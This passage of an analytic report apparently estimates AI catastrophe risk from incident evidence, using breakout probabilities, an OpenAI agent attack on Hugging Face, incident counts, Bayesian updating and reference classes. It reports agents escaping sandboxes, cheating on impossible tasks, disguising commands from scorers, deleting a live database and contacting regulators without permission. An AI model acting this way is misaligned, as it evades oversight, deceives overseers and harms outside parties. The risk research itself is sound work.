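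| Attempts allowed | Agent never gives up | Agent has a 9% chance of stopping at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

An agent that never gives up will almost certainly break out eventually. If an agent is nine times as likely to give up as to break out at any given step, its chance of ever breaking out is at most one in ten, however long it runs. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and found that its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks. Almost no agents used the message board at the three lowest settings for how long a model could reason, but about 7% did at the highest.

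Giving agents an explicit way to stop may help. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a test by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a human.

The chance of a breakout also depends on the number of agents. If 10,000 agents each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The agents at OpenAI were not independent, because one agent's discovery could spread to all the others through the message board. An analyst therefore can't treat the 700 attackers as 700 separate pieces of evidence about how often agents attack.

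### Twenty-two incidents

Bouke applied the model to 22 incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026, including the two from July. Twelve occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or similar environments that reached public services. The only one in deployment occurred in July 2025, when an agent deleted a live database.

This does not show that agents are safer in deployment. Bouke included an incident only if the developer, a tester or a public authority had reported on it, which leaves out most of what ordinary users see, such as the cases in the study of posts on X. Developers can also read logs from their own tests more easily than logs from their customers. But many tests remove safeguards and push agents towards difficult or impossible tasks, so some of the difference is probably real.

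In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent produced an effect outside its authorised scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. Nineteen involved an open route to the internet, sometimes along with another weakness such as exposed login details. Failed attempts rarely lead to a published report, so these counts can't show how often sandboxes fail. None of the reports included the number of attempts the environment had blocked, so they can't be used to estimate a or b.

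In 13 incidents, the agent carried on instead of stopping. Five reports did not mention stopping. The remaining four cases each went differently. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model also stopped, but only after it had broken into the wrong computer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error kept the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. In the fourth case, a Claude model tried to alert people by contacting regulators and the media, which it did not have permission to do.

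The Opus case would look like persistence to anyone who saw only the outcome. An engineer could fix it by repairing the command, without changing the model.

Some of these classifications are uncertain. A second reader agreed with the first on 77% of incidents about whether the agent had stopped safely. They agreed on only 55% about whether the task had been possible, mostly because one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

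Laboratory evaluations should provide better data than incident records, because testers control the environment and can record everything. Bouke examined 102 of these evaluations. Of these, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or breaches of a task's rules, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. Seventy-nine did not distinguish an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed, and only 11 fully separated blocked attempts from successful ones. None published everything needed to estimate the whole process.

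### The ratio of 47

One number from the Hugging Face incident does compare two groups. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The other 7% came from the 700 tasks that some model had solved. Bouke combines the figures as follows:

**(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) = 47**

Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. Then 93 of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks, which is 47% of that group, and seven came from the 700 solved tasks, which is 1%. An unsolved task was therefore 47 times as likely to come up on the board. This ratio doesn't depend on the assumed total of 100, because the total cancels out.

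The ratio measures discussion of tasks, so it does not mean that an agent with an impossible task was 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face. It also doesn't adjust for the number of attempts, and agents probably worked longer on tasks they couldn't solve, which gave them more chances to find the board. If they made ten times as many attempts on those tasks, the ratio per attempt would be about five. Some of the 198 tasks may also have been very hard rather than impossible.

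Even so, the ratio is large enough to suggest that unsolvable tasks contributed heavily to the incident. OpenAI could remove many of them from its tests, but agents would still encounter them in real use, where files go missing and passwords expire. The ratio doesn't measure how often agents misbehave overall. It would still be 47 if agents had discussed one in 1,000 unsolved tasks and one in 47,000 solved tasks.

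### Two laboratories with the same list

Imagine two laboratories that each run a million agents and publish a list of 20 out-of-scope effects.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attempts | 20 | 20,000 |
| Successful attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of an attempt in a run | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 100% | 0.1% |

Laboratories A and B each list 20 incidents, so readers of the lists can't tell that A has well-behaved agents and no working barrier, while B has badly behaved agents and a good barrier. If the next model is ten times as good at getting past barriers, B will have 200 incidents and A will still have 20. If neither laboratory says how many agents it ran, readers can't even calculate the rate of successes.

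The list is no better for estimating the escalation probability, q. None of Bouke's 20 out-of-scope effects became a catastrophe. If they were independent and equally likely to escalate, this would put a 95% upper limit of about 14% on q, which rules out very little. But they were not independent. Anthropic traced four incidents involving its models to evaluations built by a single partner, where a configuration error had left internet access open.

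Bouke proposes a log with one row for every attempt. Each row would record whether the task was possible, how many attempts the agent had and whether it knew the limit. It would also record whether the agent finished, stopped, hit a barrier or got through, whether any request to stop worked, and whether a monitor ended the run. With enough rows, an analyst could estimate a, b and the chance of stopping, then predict how often a similar agent would break out of a similar environment.

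Developers already hold much of the relevant data. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as bad or worse. This is useful evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's runs, provided Claude could recognise them. It does not show what the models would have done with internet access in the other runs.

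Logs can also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents ran one command while making the record show another. The examples METR found were small tests meant for the automated scorer, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. If agents become better at disguising their commands, the estimated chance of an out-of-scope attempt will be too low.

Even a perfect log of this kind would not give q, because Bouke's model ends when an agent first gets out. For the next stage, an analyst would need to know how long each escaped agent went undetected, how many systems it reached and whether it kept its access after people responded. There are a few such observations, including the six days between the end of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's alert, but none of an agent that people tried and failed to shut down for good.

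### A warning or a one-off?

In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, treated the Hugging Face attack as an early warning. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio argues that three conditions for losing control came together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

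The panel considers control lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they later regain control. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days, but a catastrophe would require a more serious loss of control. The panel concedes that the most immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control and gives no probability or date.

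Mills reports that some people at OpenAI see the attack as a one-off. They expect later incidents to be less severe because the company has improved its controls, and because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. In its own account, OpenAI also describes the attack as an outlier in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. In early experiments after the attack, the models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when OpenAI added the instructions and software from its products.

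That last result is the best evidence for the one-off view, but if agents make a thousand times as many runs in products as in tests, there could still be more incidents in total. Most of those runs would involve ordinary tasks that give an agent little reason to hack anything, so the real number could be far lower.

The elements of the attack were also less unusual than their combination. Six of Bouke's 22 incidents involved impossible tasks, and seven involved groups of agents with improvised ways to communicate. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of its systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, partly because the training had rewarded it. Even the worst event of its kind so far can have common causes, and the evidence favours the panel's view of the causes here. OpenAI may well be right, though, that an attack on this scale will not soon recur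 in the same form.

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three reviewers rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which sceptics might read as support for their view.

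This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the probability is low. Most of the studies pointed towards danger but relied on artificial situations, and none scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. The only two studies of replication disagreed. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it cannot help determine whether the attack a year later was a near miss.

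The attack supplies some of the real-world evidence that the review found lacking. Agents cheated on a large scale and tried to deceive a scorer, though nobody had designed the situation to make them do so. The attack is weaker evidence for self-preservation, because agents pressed each other to risk their own tasks for the group, and several that agreed ended their runs early as a result.

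## How incident evidence can enter a catastrophe estimate

AI agents have attacked real companies, but in about four years of mass use no AI system has caused a catastrophe. A simple rule gives the most that such a clean record can establish. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

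**p = 3/n**

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the risk is probably below 1 in 500.

### Four years or billions of conversations

If each of the four years is a trial, the limit is 3/4, or 75% a year. The rule is accurate only with more than about 30 trials, and the exact limit for four trials is 53% a year.

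Counting conversations instead of years gives a much smaller number but is no more reassuring. Suppose people had 1 billion conversations with chatbots in the first year and twice as many in each year after that, which makes 15 billion in four years. The limit is then 3 in 15 billion, or one catastrophe per 5 billion conversations. If use doubles again, there will be 16 billion conversations next year, and the limit for that year will be 3.2 catastrophes. This limit is weaker than the one from counting years because it allows the annual risk to grow with use.

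Conversations are also not independent trials of a catastrophe, because all conversations with the same model depend on the same training and much the same safeguards. If that model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a billion safe conversations with it provide almost no evidence about a successor that can. An analyst might instead treat each leading model as one trial. Thirty models without a catastrophe would give an upper limit of 10% on the probability of catastrophe per model, but this would apply to the next model only if it resembled the previous thirty.

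*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no cases of a side effect to ask how many patients took the drug, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. People would notice a sudden global disaster if anyone survived it, but they might not notice a gradual loss of control until long after it had become permanent. The absence of a recorded catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence against a gradual loss of control than against a sudden disaster.

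Drug regulators face a problem similar to that of the AI databases, since doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. The guidance instead recommends the rule of three, although it can overestimate the true frequency.

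An analyst who wants a single estimate instead of an upper limit has to add an assumption. Laplace's rule gives a 1/6, or 17%, chance of a catastrophe in the fifth year. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, gives 10%. Each method would give the same figure for any four-year-old technology that had not caused a catastrophe, including a harmless one.

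### Why past rates may not carry over

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same from trial to trial. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the leading models can handle tasks about ten times as long after a year, so even a recent incident record describes much weaker systems than those whose risk an analyst wants to forecast.

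The pace of AI improvement seems fairly certain on METR's tests, but less so in ordinary work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing more slowly than the trend. An analyst who assumed that danger grows as fast as METR's task lengths could therefore badly overestimate the danger. There is also no established formula for converting task length into escalation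 probability.

Greater capability mostly raises a projection, because a more capable agent can get past more barriers. It could also lower it somewhat, since better models make fewer ordinary mistakes and defenders can use them to catch intruders. Wider deployment raises the projection by adding opportunities for harm, while fixes lower it. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet because of "significant risks", according to reports quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If the change works as intended, agents in training will have fewer ways to reach other people's computers, and projections based on earlier incidents of that kind will be too high.

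Changes in use, in near misses per unit of use, and in the chance that a near miss escalates can easily outweigh anything an analyst learns from the starting rate. Suppose there are 20 near misses in the first year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. Suppose also that use and the chance of escalation both double every year, while fixes reduce the number of near misses per unit of use.

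| Yearly fall in near misses per unit of use | Chance of catastrophe in the first year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% |
| 75% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 3% |

An analyst who knew the first year's figures perfectly would still not know which row to use.

Rates of catastrophe have changed without anyone predicting it from the record. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which counts events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, lists nine famines of that size in the first half of the twentieth century but only one in the second. Someone forecasting in 1950 from the previous fifty years would have expected nine more by 2000.

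### Updating on a single incident

Incidents can change an estimate even without a stable ratio of incidents to catastrophes. One way to use them is to ask how much more likely an incident would be if the world were dangerous than if it were safe.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that control is hard, meaning that today's safety methods would fail on much more capable systems. Suppose also that a certain kind of incident has a 60% chance of occurring if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, control is hard in 100 and easy in 900. The incident occurs in 60 of the hard worlds and 180 of the easy ones. Control is hard in 60 of these 240 worlds, so learning that the incident has occurred raises the analyst's probability that control is hard from 10% to 25%.

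The same calculation is quicker with odds:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is 25% again.

The absence of an incident must also change the estimate. If the incident does not occur, 40 worlds where control is hard and 720 where it is easy remain, so the probability that control is hard falls to about 5%. Analysts who raise their estimate after every alarming incident but never lower it after a quiet period will grow more worried over time, whatever the actual risk.

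The probability of catastrophe depends on how likely control is to be hard, and on how likely a catastrophe is when control is hard and when it is easy. Suppose those last two chances are 20% and 1%. If an incident raises the probability that control is hard from 10% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 2.9% to about 5.8%. The incident doesn't provide the 20% and the 1%, which still have to come from an argument.

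The likelihood ratio also depends on exposure, the number of runs in which a violation could occur. Suppose each run of an agent has a three in a million chance of a particular kind of violation if control is hard, and a one in a million chance if it is easy. In 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one violation is 26% in the first case and 10% in the second, so news of a violation has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. In 100 million runs, at least one violation is practically certain in both cases, so news that one occurred is almost no evidence. The analyst would need to know whether there were about 100 violations or about 300 to distinguish the two cases.

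People who agree on all the facts of an incident can still disagree about its likelihood ratio. One analyst might think that impossible tasks and disabled safeguards would have led to the Hugging Face attack in either kind of world, and choose a ratio of 1.2. Another might think the attack would have been very surprising if control were easy, and choose 10. If both started from 10%, the first would end at 12% and the second at 53%. Experiments that change one condition at a time could narrow the gap by showing how often agents behave the same way without the unusual conditions.

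### Twenty incidents with one cause

Even if one incident triples the odds that control is hard, tripling them again for every new incident can overstate the evidence. Twenty incidents would multiply the odds by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which would raise a probability of one in a billion to 78%.

This is correct only if the incidents are independent once we know whether control is hard. Suppose instead that all twenty happened because one supplier left an internet connection open in its tests. After the first incident, the other nineteen were likely in either kind of world. Their likelihood ratios are therefore close to 1, and the twenty incidents together provide about as much evidence as one. The correct ratio for each later incident compares how likely it was in the two kinds of world, given the incidents the analyst already knew about.

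| How the twenty incidents are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that control is hard, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate causes | 3.5 billion | Almost 100% |
| Four separate causes, five incidents each | 81 | 90% |
| One cause, with each repeat 95% likely if control is hard and 90% likely if it is easy | 8.4 | 48% |
| One cause, with repeats equally likely in both cases | 3 | 25% |

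In the third row, nineteen repeats nearly triple the odds, even though each one is barely more likely when control is hard. An analyst therefore has to investigate what caused the incidents before counting them, and the public databases rarely contain enough detail. The four incidents that Anthropic traced to a single evaluation partner are an exception. Someone who read four separate news stories about them, without that explanation, might have treated them as independent and multiplied the odds by 81.

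### Filling in one step of a scenario

Analysts can also use incidents to estimate the probability of a single step in a longer path to catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can represent credible accident scenarios as event trees or Bayesian networks and assign each step a probability. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events that records how the probability of each depends on the others. Where a probability is hard to observe, analysts can use a key risk indicator, a measurement of a system's behavior that gives indirect evidence of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that analysts need a coherent scenario before they assign probabilities, because otherwise it is unclear what event each probability refers to.

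One step on a path to catastrophe might be that an AI company fails to notice an escaped agent for five days. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of this at 5% and gives that judgment as much weight as a record of 20 escapes in which one went unnoticed for that long. If four real escapes then occur and two go unnoticed for five days, the combined record is three in 24, so the analyst raises the chance to 12.5%. An analyst who gave the original judgment only as much weight as two escapes would raise it to 35%. The estimated risk from this path would rise 2.5-fold for the first analyst and sevenfold for the second.

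That is useful information about detection, but other steps in the path may have no data. If three of them are guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate for the whole path could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. For extinction, an analyst must also explain why all attempts to intervene, adapt and survive would fail, even though people live in many different places and conditions. AI incidents provide almost no evidence about those last steps. Even a perfect estimate for one path would not include the probability of catastrophe through other paths.

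Scenario models work best for harms that have happened before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers scenarios such as phishing, ransomware and espionage. It first estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI, then how much risk AI would add if they all used it fully. Suppose a criminal group makes 1,000 attempts a year, of which 1% succeed, and each success costs the victims $2 million. The baseline loss is $20 million a year. If AI lets the group make 1,500 attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the loss becomes $45 million, so AI adds $25 million. Records of AI-assisted attacks could improve the estimates of both increases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cautions that such data are scarce for rare and costly attacks.

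Carpenter and colleagues borrow a method from terrorism insurance for events with no history. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The instructions specify the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, in which one team would write a detailed catastrophe scenario and a separate community of underwriters would estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The underwriters would follow real events and revise their estimates before the next round.

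In the insurance model behind this proposal, the average yearly loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. An incident could change either number. News that agents had broken into a power company's systems might raise the expected number of blackouts, while an account of how engineers restored the power might lower the expected loss per blackout. Carpenter and colleagues argue that detailed scenarios can also reduce exaggerated fears by exposing implausible steps.

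The underwriters would still have to guess the probabilities of unprecedented events. Experts who estimated the steps of a nuclear crisis one by one differed by up to twenty orders of magnitude, and there is no obvious reason why underwriters would agree more closely about AI. The main benefit is probably a longer list of scenarios, each with the assumptions behind its estimate written down, so people can see which assumption an incident contradicts.

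### Forecasting smaller disasters

People can learn whose judgment to trust by scoring forecasts of smaller disasters, since nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. A good forecasting question specifies the amount of harm, the role of AI and a deadline. A loosely worded question about damage from AI might count the roughly $1 trillion that technology shares lost after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in 2025.

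AI systems now make many of these forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which several leading language models jointly estimate the probability of catastrophic events. It also cites expert estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, which are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If these figures are read as a single forecast, they imply a risk of just under 0.1% a year both before and after 2030, which is surprisingly constant for a technology changing so quickly.

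Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the probability of another. Conditional questions matter most here because an analyst wants to know how much a serious incident next year should change the probability of a later catastrophe. They are also hard to score, since a forecast about what follows an incident can't be tested if the incident never happens.

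Forecasts at different levels of harm can at least be checked for consistency. An AI disaster that kills at least a billion people also kills at least a thousand, so the higher death toll can't be more probable than the lower one. Traders on the prediction site Manifold broke this rule at one point, giving a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000, although few people had bet on either question.

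The severity threshold has to be low enough for events to happen soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which is about 4% a year. If a sceptic puts the chance by 2050 at 10%, ten years without such an event would have a probability of 67% under the expert's forecast and 96% under the sceptic's. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 in the sceptic's favour. A smaller, more frequent event would distinguish between forecasters much sooner. If one forecaster expects it every year and another expects it every ten years, three years without one would favour the second by about 15 to one.

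These smaller events can be evidence about catastrophe risk if people with different views about AI risk make different predictions about the next few years. This doesn't require assuming that a fixed fraction of the events would become catastrophes. For example, someone who thinks AI is hard to control might expect more agents to attack outside systems even after developers improve their controls, while someone who blames the attacks on faulty tests might expect them to stop. If both write down probabilities in advance, the outcome will also be evidence about their wider views.

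### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

All these methods need a starting probability. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for one in reference classes, which are sets of past events that the new event might belong to. The analysis covers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in every area, and uses data up to about 2023. The table shows the results for extinction over the first fifty years of such a system. The averages give more weight to the comparisons that Freitas-Groff finds more convincing.

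| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | Human extinctions (none) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Cars, drugs and meat | Serious defects | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 to 0.5% | 0.07% |
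| Other suspected threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chances of extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The fourth row is a direct attempt to calculate the probability of extinction from the AI Incident Database. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the number of people killed in each incident and extended them to 8 billion deaths. With a normal curve, whose tail thins out very quickly, the annual probability was zero. With a power law, it was between 2 and 10 in 100,000, depending on whether the count included indirect deaths and victims of repression. The answer therefore came from the choice of tail, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. (Freitas-Groff's summary gives a maximum of 0.1% over fifty years, but fifty years at the highest annual rate comes to the 0.5% in the table.)

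Freitas-Groff calls this class uninformative about extinction because at most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone, and fewer than ten had by the most reasonable count. The database is much larger now, but most of the new entries are about fraud and fake images, so a new fit would have the same problem.

The other classes contain better data but depend just as much on what the analyst chooses to count. About half of all very large animal species died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only species that resembles superhuman AI, the starting probability is 50%. But there are eight living great ape species, including humans, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives 6%, and averaging over roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

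For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, it gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) that the next one causes extinction. Grouping similar inventions leaves about ten and gives a probability of 4.5%, while counting them separately gives about ninety and a probability of 0.5%. The estimates differ only because the second divides the same history into more trials.

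Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six, with averages from about 0.03% to 4% depending on how the estimates are averaged. A separate set of comparisons, including the share of the economy that governments control, suggests that superhuman AI would end up controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have. Those figures aren't probabilities of catastrophe, because control of resources need not be harmful or permanent.

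### A weak frequency or an explicit argument?

Freitas-Groff bases the case for reference classes on research about forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that people who compare a problem with past cases usually make more realistic estimates than equally skilled people who reason only about its details. The best forecasters also tend to begin with a frequency and then adjust it. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* adds that stories about the future are usually too specific to be probable, and that they describe simple chains of events, while real disasters often have several causes.

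A historical frequency can also show how strong the argument for a high estimate needs to be. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates that events that kill at least a tenth of humanity within a decade occur at a rate of about 0.2% a year, which implies a chance of roughly 5% by 2050 from all causes. Someone who gives AI alone a 50% chance of killing that many people by then is claiming that AI will be about fourteen times as dangerous as everything else in the past five centuries. That may be true, but the newness of AI is not enough to support it, since none of the many earlier technologies directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. The essay argues that the features AI shares with epidemics and armies, such as the ability to copy itself and to coordinate, are better reasons for concern.

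Critics argue against relying on a weak frequency because it can come from the wrong set of events. They call the resulting dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with one it prefers. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people also use such comparisons to end a discussion. Freitas-Groff replies that a frequency should begin the discussion, and that even a dispute over reference classes is useful because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on.

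Explicit arguments have a different weakness, which is that the final number may have little connection with the reasoning. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the practice of making up a figure when there are too many considerations to keep in mind. Still, people can test a good argument's premises one at a time, such as the claim that agents hide their actions from monitors, whereas a frequency calculated from unrelated incidents has no such premises to test. Collecting more of the same incidents only makes that frequency look more precise.

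Even a weak estimate based on the frequency of past events is preferable to a long chain of guesses when those events share causes with the catastrophe. Most AI incidents do not, so a frequency calculated from them deserves less weight than a careful argument. The histories of other catastrophes and of intelligent species are better starting points, though they are still only loosely comparable to an AI catastrophe.

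Freitas-Groff suggests combining the two approaches by starting from a reference class and then using arguments to adjust the odds. Incidents could adjust the odds in the same way, but they would have to be strong evidence to bring people with different starting estimates into agreement. Suppose one person starts from Freitas-Groff's lower average of 0.03% and another from the higher average of 4%. If both accept evidence that is three times more likely in a world headed for extinction than in one that is not, they move to 0.09% and 11%. If the evidence is a hundred times more likely, they move to 3% and 81%, which are still far apart.
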